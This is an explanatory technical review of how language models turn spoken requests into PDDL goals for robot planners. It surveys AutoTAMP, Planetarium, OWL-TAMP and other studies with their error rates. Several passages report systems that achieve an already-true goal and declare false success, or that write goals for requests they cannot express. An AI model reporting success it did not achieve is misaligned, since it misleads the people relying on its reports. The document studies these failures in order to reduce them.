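Here $m$ is the mug, $c$ the cupboard, $p$ the plate and $f$ the floor. The first part requires the mug to reach the cupboard within two minutes. The second requires the mug to stay out of the cupboard until the mug is empty, and the third requires the plate to stay off the floor throughout. PDDL3's trajectory constraints could express the second and third parts.

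AutoTAMP checks the formula in two ways. First, a rule-based program looks for syntax errors and returns any it finds to the model, for up to five rounds. Then the planner computes a trajectory, and the model receives the sequence of states with their times, such as being in the road at time 0 and in the red kitchen at 0.5. If the model judges that the sequence doesn't match the instruction, it rewrites the formula and both checks start again, for up to three rounds.

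Chen and colleagues compared this with having the model choose the sequence of subtasks itself. The percentages of tasks that GPT-4 completed in their single-robot tests were:

| Test | Model plans, with feedback | Translation, no checks | Syntax check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, no strict time limit | 92 | 43.5 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| House, strict time limit | 49 | 42 | 59 | 82 |
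| Maze with keys and locked doors | 0 | 42.7 | 70 | 87.7 |

The model did better by planning directly when any route to the right rooms was acceptable. Translating the instruction into a formula worked better when the task had hard limits on time or on the order of actions, but unchecked formulas still failed more than half the time. Checking the formulas against the instruction as well as for syntax raised the success rate by 18 to 23 percentage points over checking syntax alone.

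In these tests, however, the robots only moved around flat maps, and a formula could only refer to entering or not entering a named room. The STL planner doesn't apply directly to picking things up, so Chen and colleagues had to add another planner for a demonstration in which a simulated arm sorted objects by colour. They also left out the check against the instruction in that demonstration.

A person using this design has more to read than a goal clause, and nested time operators are hard to follow for anyone who hasn't studied logic. The sequence of states is much easier to follow because it lists where the robot will be and when. Like the goal, though, it leaves out anything the system has no predicate for.

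### Ruling out bad goals while the model writes

AutoTAMP repairs a formula after the model has finished it, but a program can also prevent syntax errors while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program can block the tokens that would break the grammar of PDDL, so the model can only produce a well-formed goal.

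Blocking tokens can make a model continue with a word it had given a low probability. Suppose a model has written `(in mug` and gives a probability of 90% to `shelf`, 6% to `cupboard` and 4% to `sink`. The grammar lists the kitchen's objects, and `shelf` isn't one of them. Blocking `shelf` raises the probability of `cupboard` to 60% and `sink` to 40%. The model then continues with one of these words, and the finished goal doesn't show that the word's original probability was low.

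Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, correct for it by writing several drafts in parallel. The method aims to sample a complete text $x$ from the distribution

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,\Phi(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability the language model gives to the text, $\Phi(x)$ is a score from the checking programs, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. At each step the program does three things:

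1. It extends every draft by one token that the grammar allows.
2. It updates each draft's weight.
3. It resamples, which tends to drop drafts with low weights and copy those with high ones.

The new weight of a draft is

$$w_t = w_{t-1}\cdot L(x_{<t})\cdot\frac{\Phi_{\mathrm{exp}}(x_{<t}\,x_t)}{\Phi_{\mathrm{exp}}(x_{<t})}.$$

$L(x_{<t})$ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. In the example it is 0.1, so the draft loses nine tenths of its weight and will probably be replaced by one whose allowed tokens had a higher total probability. $\Phi_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the score from a check that is too slow to run on every possible next token. For planning goals, this check simulates a plan known to be correct and tests whether the final state agrees with the part of the goal written so far.

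If the correct plan ends with the emptied mug in the cupboard, a draft that includes `(in mug sink)` fails the check. A draft that contains only `(in mug cupboard)` passes, and so does one that also requires the mug to be empty. The check can therefore catch a wrong literal but not a missing one.

Loula and colleagues tested the method on block-stacking goals with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and ten drafts at a time. The model alone wrote the correct goal in 6.3% of cases, and adding the grammar raised that only to 8.6%. Scoring finished drafts with the simulated plan gave 28.9%, and the full method gave 41.9%. Without the simulated plan, the method still reached 40.1%, using only the grammar, the weights and the resampling. Most of the gain on this task seems to come from abandoning unpromising drafts early, with the simulated plan adding little more.

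The plan check would also be hard to use in a home, because a household robot needs the goal before it can make a plan. In these tests, a correct plan was already available, and the prompt included it. The grammar doesn't need an existing plan and would work with any of the designs here. Its output is still one goal clause, so what the person reads doesn't change.

### From photographs to a problem file

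In the designs above, the model gets its information about the scene from text, but a vision-language model (VLM) can use photographs instead. In the task defined by He et al., the model receives images of the starting scene, an instruction in English and a domain file, and must write the problem file. They tested five ways of doing this with GPT-5.2 and an open model, Qwen3-VL-235B.

In the most direct pipeline, the model writes the file directly from the photographs. In a second, it first writes a caption, which for the kitchen would describe how many dishes there are, where each one is and what state it is in. In a third, it first writes a scene graph, a list of the objects and all the literals that hold among them, and then turns that list into PDDL. In the last two, the model names the objects, a program generates every possible literal, and the model marks each one true or false, in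 a single call in one pipeline and in a separate call for each literal in the other. With seven names in the kitchen, `on` and `in` alone yield 84 candidates, most of them absurd, such as `(in cupboard mug)`.

An existing visual test consisted of ten computer-rendered block problems, each with one clean picture. He and colleagues added two harder tests. Blocksworld-Real has 102 problems with real blocks in a robotics laboratory, and plans average 12 steps. A camera on a robot arm swept around the blocks, and the model receives four of the frames, some blurred or partly blocked. ALFRED-Multi has 150 simulated household tasks, such as heating a meal in a microwave, with four to six images per task on average. In both tests, the model may have to combine several views to get the whole scene.

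All five pipelines beat direct planning, in which the model lists actions straight from the images. Direct planning did poorly on all three tests with both models, but the comparison is a little unfair because He and colleagues limited each output to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to reason through a long plan. They suggest that a lack of extended reasoning explains the poor results.

Captions helped Qwen3-VL, but GPT-5.2 did about as well or better when it wrote the file directly. Marking every possible literal true or false helped neither model. Every file from every pipeline compiled, so syntax was no longer a problem.

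The models usually erred by leaving things out. Recall, the share of necessary items that a file contained, was consistently lower than precision, the share of the file's items that were correct. In one GPT-5.2 pipeline, every object listed was correct, but the files included only 66% of the objects in the reference files. The planner also needs two facts to pick up a block from the table, that the block is on the table and that its top is clear, and models often recorded only one of them.

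If a fact is missing from the initial state, the error is usually noticed because the planner finds no plan and the robot does nothing. But leaving a literal out of the goal, as with the coffee, only makes the problem easier, so the planner succeeds and nothing seems wrong. The initial state was clearly the least accurate part of the file for Qwen3-VL. GPT-5.2 described the initial state about as accurately as the goal, or more so, so better vision alone won't remove the unnoticed errors in the goal.

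The problem file for the kitchen has seven objects, four initial facts and one goal literal, so a reader has about twelve things to check against the room, but a real building has far more. *UniPlan* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a robot that works across an indoor space with 18 doors and more than 100 objects. GPT-5.2 receives photographs of the relevant places and writes the objects, their states and the goal. Ordinary code adds the facts the system already has on record: where the robot is, which hands are free, how the rooms connect and which doors are closed.

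UniPlan succeeded about 84% of the time on 50 tasks that people had suggested. When GPT-5.2 wrote the whole file, including the map, success fell to about 65% in spaces without closed doors and to 31% in spaces with them. When GPT-5.2 planned directly from the images, it succeeded between 17.5% and 40.5% of the time, though its reasoning mode was off.

Ye and colleagues found that errors in describing the state of objects, such as missing initial facts, caused failures in 7.5% of all runs, and misread instructions caused failures in 2%. Dividing the file also makes it easier to inspect. The connections between rooms come from a map and don't change with the request, so readers can concentrate on what the model wrote. They still need to know the vocabulary, which in this domain had 79 predicates before the navigation ones were added.

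### When the robot has seen only part of the scene

The photographs may not show everything that matters. For example, a mug that isn't on the table may be inside a closed cupboard. PDDL can't record that a fact is unknown, since missing facts count as false. The model can either write down only what the robot has observed or fill the gaps with guesses.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls these strategies conservative and aggressive. A conservative file usually doesn't contain enough facts to reach the person's goal, so the model writes an intermediate goal. In the kitchen, that might be `(open cupboard)`, after which the robot looks inside and updates the file. An aggressive file might list the mug as being in the sink because mugs are often there, and the planner uses that guess to make a complete plan. If the sink is empty,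 the model revises the guess.

They compared the conservative and aggressive strategies in two text-based worlds, one about finding a coin in nine rooms and one about household objects, using Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Both strategies solved similar numbers of problems. In the coin world, the conservative strategy led to far fewer failed attempts. The aggressive one needed about 40% fewer calls to the model, but only when the prompt included statistics about how the rooms tend to connect. In the household world, the aggressive strategy led to fewer failures than the conservative one.

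The models wrote those statistics into the problem files almost as facts. Given a sentence saying that one room lies west of another 83% of the time, a model could write simply that it does. The robot had never observed at least 30% of the room connections in the aggressive files. This makes the files harder to inspect, because a guess in PDDL looks exactly like an observation. The drawback of conservative files is that their goal clause may be `(open cupboard)`, which is correct for that round but doesn't show the reader what the robot will later do with the mug.

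A system can also keep the model's guesses out of the goal. In *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (Kim, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the goal literals come from outside the model. GPT-4o answers multiple-choice questions about where an object is likely to be, such as whether a toaster is in the kitchen, bathroom, living room or garage. The system turns the answers into probabilities, updates them as the robot looks around, and lowers the planner's penalty for searching the likelier places. A bad guess wastes time but doesn't change which object the robot is looking for. In simulation, this method cut planning and execution time by 62.7% on average compared with a version that lacked the common-sense knowledge.

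In *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026), the robot looks around before a vision-language model (VLM) writes the task goals. The VLM, either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposes exploratory steps such as opening doors, then uses the new images to decide whether to start the task, look further or stop. If it decides to start, it writes a series of subgoals in English, and another call translates them into literals from a fixed vocabulary. PDDLStream plans the motions for each subgoal.

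In a simulated kitchen, a robot was asked for chicken soup with salt, pepper and carrot when there was no carrot. With GPT-5.5, the robot searched every relevant place and then stopped in 95% of runs. A simpler system, whose prompt only told the model to explore and to stop if the task was impossible, did so in 15%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 80% and 25%.

In another test, the request was only for "chicken soup", but a run counted as complete only if the robot also added salt and pepper. With GPT-5.5, the original system, which plans without a separate search, completed 15% of runs, and searching first raised this to 95%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, searching first raised completion from 0% to 35%. The runs that still failed often did so because the robot found the salt in one side of the cupboard and didn't open the other. Each percentage is based on 20 runs.

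The scoring assumes that someone who asks for chicken soup wants it seasoned, which is reasonable for most people but wrong for someone on a low-salt diet. The subgoals are in plain English, which makes them the easiest output here to read, although the planner works from the literals they are translated into. Because the subgoals also depend on what the robot finds, a person who wanted to notice the salt in time would have to read the list after the robot had opened the cupboard and before it started to cook.

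## How often is the translated goal wrong, and in what ways?

On small textbook planning problems, the best models tested in 2026 write a correct problem file more than 90% of the time. In 2024, GPT-4o's rate was about 25%, on a set with much larger problems. But these tests mostly describe the desired outcome in full. Requests that leave things unsaid, such as "put the mug away", have caused many more errors, and researchers have measured those errors less.

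### When two goals mean the same thing

To count wrong goals, researchers need a test that rejects them but accepts every correct way of writing the right goal. A planner can't detect a wrong goal, since it can find a plan for `(in glass cupboard)` as easily as for `(in mug cupboard)`. Comparing the text with a reference answer rejects goals that are correct but written differently.

Suppose there are three blocks, a, b and c, and somebody wants a on b and b on c. Two possible goals are:

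```
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))

(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)
            (on-table c) (clear a) (arm-empty)))
```

The literal `(clear a)` means that nothing is on top of a. The second goal's three extra literals make no difference with only three blocks, because once a is on b and b is on c, no other block can be under c, on top of a or in the robot's hand. With a fourth block, d, the first goal allows d to end up in any of those places, while the second requires it to be on the table.

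Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, devised a test that handles both cases. They call two planning problems equivalent if renaming the objects of one turns it into the other. Let $s_i$ be a problem's initial state, $S_g$ the set of all states that satisfy its goal, and $f$ a one-to-one renaming. Problems 1 and 2 are equivalent if some $f$ gives

$$s_i^2 = \{f(p) : p \in s_i^1\} \quad \text{and} \quad S_g^2 = \big\{\{f(p) : p \in s\} : s \in S_g^1\big\}.$$

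The full definition also requires the possible states and actions to correspond, and they do here because both problems use the same domain file. The test detects both missing requirements and unwanted extra ones, so it is broader than Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition of a misaligned goal.

The program compares two problem files in three steps:

1. It turns each file into two scene graphs, one for the initial state and one for the goal. A scene graph has a node for every object and a node for every literal, with labelled edges from each literal to its objects. The labels include each object's position in the literal, so `(on a b)` and `(on b a)` produce different graphs.
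2. It completes each goal by adding every literal that must be true whenever the goal is met. In the three-block example, it adds `(on-table c)`, `(clear a)` and `(arm-empty)` to the first goal. If there is a fourth block, it adds nothing.
3. It joins the two graphs for each file and looks for an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching of the nodes that preserves every edge and label. If it finds one, the files describe the same task.

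Some requests, such as "make a tower of height 3", don't identify the objects. For these, the program matches the initial states and the goals separately, so any choice of blocks passes.

The completion step needs hand-written rules for each domain. In the block domain, one rule adds that the arm is empty if the goal already determines where every block is. Zuo and colleagues wrote rules for stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles, but a kitchen would need its own. Adding `(hand-empty)` to `(in mug cupboard)` changes the goal, because the robot could otherwise finish the task still holding the plate.

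### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Zuo and colleagues generated Planetarium's 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and PDDL problem files from templates. Some descriptions give every fact, for example which block is on which. Others are summaries, such as a request to turn each stack of blocks upside down.

When GPT-4o translated descriptions from the test set, 96.1% of its files were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. A planner would therefore have found a plan for most of the wrong files without reporting an error. The best result in these 2024 tests, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, an open model that the researchers had trained further on Planetarium's examples.

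The 24.8% overstates how often GPT-4o misunderstood the task. The supplied block and ball domain files don't divide objects into types, but other versions do, and the models kept adding types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. Their test also fails a file with a correct goal if one fact in the initial state is wrong.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) applied the same equivalence test to newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems. On the first attempt and without a worked example, GPT-4.1-mini got 18.3% right, GPT-5.5 got 93.2% (four wrong files out of 59) and Claude Opus 4.7 got 96.7% (two out of 60). With so few errors, the difference between the two stronger models means little.

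These results also show why the completion step matters. A simpler comparison, which allowed different object names but otherwise required the same list of facts, accepted only 73% of Opus 4.7's files. Nearly a quarter of its files listed different facts from the reference but still described the same task.

The newer scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's. The classical problems on which Rosa and colleagues could run the equivalence test averaged 13 initial facts and about five goal literals, whereas 97% of the problems in the full Planetarium dataset have more than 20 facts and literals combined. But the smaller problems weren't trivial, since GPT-4.1-mini failed most of them.

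Problems with numbers and durations may be harder. Rosa and colleagues tested models on 60 such problems, each of which also specified a quantity to minimise or maximise. GPT-5.5's first attempt matched the reference in 6.7% of cases, and Opus 4.7's in 23.3%. These figures come from the simpler comparison because no equivalence test exists for these domains, so some of the mismatched files may have been correct. Recurring faults included missing starting values and a missing or wrong quantity to optimise.

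### Ninety requests, half of them inexpressible

A person giving orders to a robot doesn't know which predicates it has. Balyo and colleagues tested what models do when a request can't be stated in the available vocabulary. They used 90 requests, half of them inexpressible, across eight domains, four from planning competitions and four modelled on video games. Employees of the researchers' company wrote the requests, and more than half came from people who had no experience with PDDL and hadn't seen the domain files.

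The prompt told the model to write a goal clause if it could, or otherwise to reply that the goal could not be expressed and explain why. The results for six models from 2025 were:

| Model | Correct | Wrote a goal for an inexpressible request | Rejected an expressible request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |
| o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
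| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |

The percentages imply that about 33 of the 540 answers were wrong. In 27 of these, a model misjudged whether the request was expressible, and one was a syntax error. In the remaining five or so, a model wrote a valid but wrong goal for an expressible request, which is roughly 2% of the 270 answers to such requests.

The two mistakes about expressibility have different consequences. Rejecting a request that the system could have handled is a nuisance, but the person at least finds out. In the other 18 cases, a model wrote a goal that couldn't have captured the request, and a planner might well have achieved that goal. One of the inexpressible requests was to eliminate a bot, a computer-controlled opponent, with a shotgun. A goal that requires only the bot's elimination looks reasonable but omits the shotgun requirement. A designer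 can add predicates or have the system ask for a different request, but only if someone notices the problem.

Models wrote a goal for about 7% of the inexpressible requests, even though the prompt warned them about such requests and listed possible reasons a goal couldn't be expressed. An earlier version of the prompt led to many more of these errors. The scoring was also lenient, because a model that said an inexpressible goal couldn't be expressed was marked correct whatever reason it gave.

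Even the division into expressible and inexpressible requests is debatable. Balyo and colleagues classed "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as expressible. A goal clause can require 40,000 resources but not speed, which belongs in the planner's cost function. A model could therefore receive full credit for a goal that omitted the request for speed.

### Why the scores are so far apart

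GPT-4o's 24.8% on Planetarium and the 92% to 96% in Balyo and colleagues' test come from very different tasks. One difference is how much the model has to write. More than half of Planetarium's block problems have between 41 and 60 facts and literals. If a model had a 98% chance of getting each item right, independently of the others, it would get a goal with two literals right 96% of the time, but a problem file with 50 facts only 36% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, but a long file still gives the model many more chances to make one.

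The requests also differ. In half of Balyo and colleagues' cases, the right answer was that the goal couldn't be expressed. Many of the others nearly spelled out the literals, as in "Shot 1 must contain cocktail 4". Planetarium's summarised descriptions leave more to the model. To turn every stack upside down, for example, it has to work out and write down each block's new position.

GPT-5.5's and Opus 4.7's results on whole problem files suggest that newer models explain part of the gap. But GPT-4.1-mini scored 18.3% on Planetarium problems, while the larger GPT-4.1 scored 92% on Balyo and colleagues' requests. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the difference in tasks probably explains much of a gap that wide.

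For the mug, the goal-only figure is more relevant if the model doesn't have to supply the objects and initial state. If the model writes the whole file, the robot can fail even when the goal is right, because the file may have the plate in the wrong place.

### Six kinds of error

The table sorts the errors into six kinds, with examples from the kitchen, because a single percentage doesn't show what a robot would do with the wrong goals. Some examples add a second mug or a cupboard door that the robot can open and close.

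| Error | Request | Goal | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Put the mug away" | `(in mug sink)` | The mug ends up in the sink, but the person meant the cupboard |
| Wrong object | "Put away the mug next to the plate" | `(in mug2 cupboard)` | The robot puts away the other mug |
| Order or counting | "Put the glass on the plate" | `(on plate glass)` | The robot balances the plate on the glass |
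| Omitted condition | "Put the mug away" | `(in mug cupboard)` | The coffee stays in the mug |
| Added condition | "Put the mug away" | `(and (in mug cupboard) (open cupboard))` | The robot leaves the cupboard open |
| Invented object | "Put an orange on the table" | `(on orange1 table)` | The planner rejects the goal or plans for an orange that doesn't exist |

Most of the figures for particular kinds of request come from Xie and colleagues' 2023 tests of GPT-3.5. That model is now very old, so its scores are a poor guide to how often current models fail, but the tests are still useful for showing what can go wrong.

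**Ambiguity.** When a request has several reasonable readings, the model has to choose one, and the goal doesn't show that others were possible. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to put one book next to another. When they added that the second book should stay where it was, the goal was right 99% of the time. Without that instruction, the model wrote goals that moved both books to a new location. Those goals met the literal request, but most people would expect the second book to stay put.

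**Wrong object.** Sometimes the model picks the wrong object even when the request makes clear which one the person means. When asked to put a key chain in the box that contained two books, GPT-3.5 chose correctly 96% of the time. With three books, this fell to 74%. In a harder version, a book was in a box inside another box on a sofa, and the request was to put the key chain on the sofa with the book, but not in a box. Only 53% of the goals were right.

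Some of these mistakes happened after the model had found the relevant fact. When told to move an object to the box with more books, GPT-3.5 could usually identify that box if asked directly, even in cases where its goal named the wrong one.

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) tested 18 language models on tasks from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. For the task "serve a meal", every model wrote that the chicken should be on the table, while the reference goal has it on a plate. People say "put the chicken on the table", and the models translated the phrase word for word.

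GPT-3.5 wrote 98.67% of goals correctly when Xie and colleagues described the position of each block in turn, for example that the green block is on top of the black block. When they instead listed the blocks of each stack in order, it wrote about 52% correctly. The model tended to get the order wrong when the list ran from top to bottom. Both kinds of request specify the arrangement completely, so a person would have no reason to expect more errors from the second.

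GPT-3.5 scored lowest, at 14.5%, on requests with several blocks of the same colour, such as a red block on top of another red block. In most cases, it chose the right blocks but stacked them in the wrong order.

GPT-3.5 wrote correct goals for 57% of requests for a stack with a given number of blocks and 55% of requests for a given number of equal stacks. It often copied the numbers from the sample translation in the prompt. If the sample had two stacks, it might write a goal with two stacks when the request was for four. In one comparison, it wrote correct goals for 32% of the twelve-block problems when the sample had four blocks, and 99% when the sample had twelve. It also did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about which blocks were on the table or on each other. Xie and colleagues concluded that it was following the pattern of the sample without understanding the predicates.

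Some translated goals **omit conditions**, as with the unemptied mug. Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, studied such omissions by describing the same kinds of problem in more and less natural English. The models did worse on the block problems as the descriptions became more natural. If someone says that a block is at the top of a stack, a listener knows that nothing is on it, but the models often failed to add the literal `clear`.

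They then examined 20 of GPT-4o's failures on the natural descriptions and found errors in the problem file in 18. They also examined 20 failures on a version of the block domain with nonsense names, where the description listed every fact explicitly, and found no errors in the problem file. GPT-4o copied the facts correctly despite the strange names, so the main difficulty with the natural descriptions was probably the facts they left unstated.

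Omissions can be common even when the model has a full list of the available predicates. In Li and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro included only 7% of the required relations between objects in VirtualHome, but 77% in BEHAVIOR. Some recorded omissions are not clear mistakes. The reference goal for a task about cleaning sneakers requires the shoes to be on the floor at the end, and all the models left this out, but someone who keeps shoes on a rack would prefer the models' version.

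**Added conditions.** Xie and colleagues scored household goals by two standards. A goal met the loose standard if it contained everything the request needed, and the strict standard if it also had no unnecessary conditions. For "Clean up the kitchen", GPT-3.5 scored 90% on the loose standard and 35% on the strict one in only 20 tests, so 11 goals contained everything needed plus at least one unnecessary condition. For "Prepare a meal", the scores were 90% and 60%.

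Li and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models. The best performer in VirtualHome, o1-preview, included 65% of the reference goals' conditions in its own goals, but only 32% of the conditions it wrote were in the references. In BEHAVIOR, the figures were 85% and 78%. Some of the extra conditions in VirtualHome may have been reasonable guesses, since some tasks there are as vague as "work".

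Many of the added conditions were steps on the way to the goal. For the task of having a drink, GPT-4o required the freezer to be open and the water to be in the glass. Both might be true at some point during the task, but an ordinary PDDL goal describes the final state, so the robot would have to finish with the freezer open and the water still in the glass. An added condition can also make a task impossible. If the goal for the mug included both `(holding mug)` and `(in mug cupboard)`, the planner couldn't satisfy it, assuming the robot has to let go of the mug to put it away.

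Whether a model omits more than it adds depends on the task. A set of photographs, as in He and colleagues' tests, contains many visible facts that a model can miss, while a short, vague instruction leaves out details that the model may add.

When Xie and colleagues asked for two oranges on the table and the problem file had no oranges, GPT-3.5 created two and put them in the goal. When they asked for a sliced plate, it wrote a goal in which the plate was sliced, although it answered correctly when asked directly whether plates can be sliced. Telling the model to ask a question if a request was unachievable helped with the oranges but not with the plate.

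The seriousness of an invented object depends on which parts of the file the model writes. If it writes only the goal clause, the planner rejects `orange1` because the problem file doesn't list it. A model that writes the whole file can also add the orange to the list of objects and give it a location. The planner may then find a valid plan, and the mistake goes unnoticed until the robot reaches for the orange. The Embodied Agent Interface's scoring program counts invented objects and states separately from missing and extra conditions, according to the documentation page *Goal Interpretation*.

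### Which errors newer models still make

Syntax errors and invented predicates have almost disappeared. Only one of the 540 answers in Balyo and colleagues' test had invalid syntax. In Rosa and colleagues' tests on Planetarium problems, every file from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 was valid PDDL and fitted the domain file after at most two rounds of repair. Errors of meaning are harder to remove. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu's *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* also found this when models wrote domain files. Error messages helped fix most syntax errors, but many semantic errors remained.

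Models now handle order and counting much better, at least for small problems. Planetarium's tasks include swapping the contents of two rooms and distributing balls evenly, which require the kind of reasoning that GPT-3.5 lacked. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got nearly all of their sample of Planetarium tasks right. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini still had trouble tracking which balls were in which room, which ones the robot was carrying and which grippers were free.

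Choosing the wrong object seems to be less common as well. Misread instructions caused few failures in Ye and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.2. People suggested the tasks, so the results are better evidence about everyday requests than the block problems are.

Models still leave things out, as GPT-5.2 did with He and colleagues' photographs. Rosa and colleagues list incomplete initial states among the recurring errors in their tests. They also found that a file could pass every automatic check without being faithful to the description. Models from 2025 sometimes wrote goals for requests that were ambiguous or impossible to express, and Balyo and colleagues' test had 18 such cases.

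The evidence on added conditions is weaker. The models Li and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and the later tests give a model little reason to add anything, because most of them describe the desired arrangement in detail. Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that much of their English is close to the target PDDL, and they suggest testing more informal and incomplete requests. We therefore can't assume that Opus 4.7 would match its 96.7% on blocks, balls and tiles when asked to "clean up the kitchen". Someone would also have to write a reference goal to score that request, and people may disagree on whether a mug in the sink counts as clean.

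## What happens when the planner has no predicate for what the person wants?

The system can refuse the request, or it can write the closest goal that its vocabulary allows. The robot may then achieve that goal and report success even though the person didn't get what they asked for. Some newer systems instead have a model supply the missing concept as a short program or a new predicate.

*Open-World Task and Motion Planning via Vision-Language Model Generated Constraints* (Kumar, Shen et al., 2024) uses the example request "put the banana near the other fruit". A banana, an apple and a pear are on a table, and a milk carton close to the banana keeps the gripper from reaching the banana. The planner has a predicate for `on` but none for `near`.

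### Refusing, or achieving the wrong goal

Refusing is safer, but Balyo and colleagues found that models don't always refuse when they should, even if the prompt tells them how. Tanaka and colleagues note that VLM-TAMP, the earlier system they compared theirs with, had no explicit way to stop when the robot couldn't fulfil an instruction. They added one, but designed it for missing objects, such as the carrot for the soup. In the banana scene, every object is present, but the planner has no predicate for nearness.

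A system that doesn't refuse might write `(on banana table)`. The banana is already on the table, so a plan with no actions satisfies the goal. The robot stays still and reports that it has finished, which is a false success because it hasn't done what the person wanted.

A better translator wouldn't help here. Even a model that understands "near" perfectly can't express it with `on`.

### How OWL-TAMP adds the missing concept

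Kumar and colleagues' system, OWL-TAMP, keeps the planner's existing predicates. A VLM attaches English descriptions to some of the robot's actions, and then turns those descriptions into Python programs that test positions. For example, a simplified version of the action for putting something down looks like this:

```
place(description d, object o, grasp g, pose p, arm configuration q)
  constraints:    the arm can reach pose p with grasp g
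                  VLMConstraint(d, o, p)
  preconditions:  the robot is holding o
                  o would not collide with anything at p
  effects:        o is at p, and the hand is empty
```

The description `d` and the predicate `VLMConstraint` are the new parts. The predicate is true if putting the object at pose `p` satisfies the description. The VLM writes the predicate's definition for each request, so engineers don't define it in advance.

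The algorithm has six steps:

1. A program lists all the actions the robot might be able to take. It finds them with a quick search that ignores anything the actions undo, and it uses placeholders for poses, grasps and descriptions to keep the list finite.
2. The program lists the literals that are true at the start or that one of those actions could make true.
3. The VLM receives both lists, the camera images and the request. It chooses a partial plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and goal literals $l_1, \dots, l_k$, and writes a description for each action.
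4. The program adds a new literal, $\mathrm{Executed}(i)$, to the effects of $a_i$ and to the preconditions of $a_{i+1}$. The robot therefore has to take the chosen actions in order.
5. The VLM writes a Python test for each description that a `VLMConstraint` has to enforce.
6. The planner looks for a plan that passes every test, meets the usual physical constraints and achieves the goal

$$G = \{l_1, \dots, l_k\} \cup \{\mathrm{Executed}(n)\}.$$

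For the banana, the partial plan can be a single placing action with the description "place the banana near the apple and pear". The goal might then be `On(banana, table)` and `Executed(1)`. The first literal is already true, so only the second requires the robot to act.

The planner may add other actions before, between or after the ones the VLM chose, so the VLM can leave out the step of picking up the banana before placing it. The VLM also doesn't have to account for the milk carton, because the planner finds that the carton blocks every grasp and adds steps to move it.

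A simplified test for the banana, with distances in metres, could be:

```
def test_banana_pose(p):
    return (abs(p.x - apple.x) < 0.1 and abs(p.y - apple.y) < 0.1 and
            abs(p.x - pear.x)  < 0.1 and abs(p.y - pear.y)  < 0.1)
```

The planner samples poses that the arm can reach and rejects those that fail the test. In this version, "near" means within 10 centimetres of each fruit in both directions. If the apple and the pear are 30 centimetres apart along one side of the table, no pose can pass, so the planner will find no plan.

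### Fewer false successes

Kumar and colleagues tested OWL-TAMP with GPT-4o and a simulated robot arm on ten tasks. They ran each task ten times, varying where the objects started. In one task, the robot had to put all the fruit to the left of a line. In another, it had to set up a cup so that somebody could pour coffee into it, which meant turning the cup the right way up. The longest task needed at least ten actions.

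OWL-TAMP succeeded in 92% of the runs, including every run on seven of the tasks. Direct translation into a symbolic goal succeeded only on the three simplest tasks, where the existing predicates could express what the person wanted.

Kumar and colleagues also measured false successes on the seven tasks that needed more than this. They tested versions of OWL-TAMP without the Python tests and without the partial plan too. Their percentages work out to these numbers:

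| Method | False successes in 70 runs |
|---|---|
| Direct translation | 56 |
| OWL-TAMP without the Python tests | 32 |
| OWL-TAMP without the partial plan | 7 |
| OWL-TAMP | 1 |

In the breakdown by task, the "No VLM" row appears to be direct translation. The Python tests made the largest difference. A partial plan can ensure that the robot picks up the fruit and puts it down, but without a test the fruit can land on either side of the line.

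Direct translation produced a false success in every run of the fruit and coffee tasks. The planner sampled no grasps or poses in those runs, which suggests that the robot never moved. This is probably because the model wrote goals, such as `On(cup, table)`, that were true from the start.

OWL-TAMP's failures usually came from constraints that nothing could satisfy. One task was to put a strawberry in a pan to cook and then move it to a bowl. Four of the ten runs failed because GPT-4o wrote a test that required the strawberry to be in the pan and the bowl at the same time. The planner can try other actions and poses, but the system has no way to correct a faulty test. In another task, the tests were right but the planner ran out of samples before it found a pose that passed.

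Unlike an impossible test, one that is too loose doesn't stop the robot. If the test for "near" allowed two metres, the robot could leave the banana at the far end of the table and report success.

OWL-TAMP was also slower than the same planner with hand-written constraints, which took between 14 and 81 seconds per task. OWL-TAMP took between 47 and 174 seconds on average, and roughly half of that went on calls to the model.

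### Nineteen requests to a real robot

Kumar and colleagues then gave a two-armed robot 19 requests, such as "Stack the blocks into a tower by increasing hue" and "Throw away anything not vegan in the purple bin". It completed all 19 without any changes to the system between tasks. It also failed on several similar tasks and variants, so the 19 successes demonstrate what it can do but don't measure its success rate. Errors in perception and control caused most of the failures. Among OWL-TAMP's own errors, impossible constraints were again the most common, such as one requiring two objects to collide.

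One of the 19 requests was "Clean the plate", and the robot's task was to put a sponge on top of the plate, though most people would say that this doesn't make the plate clean.

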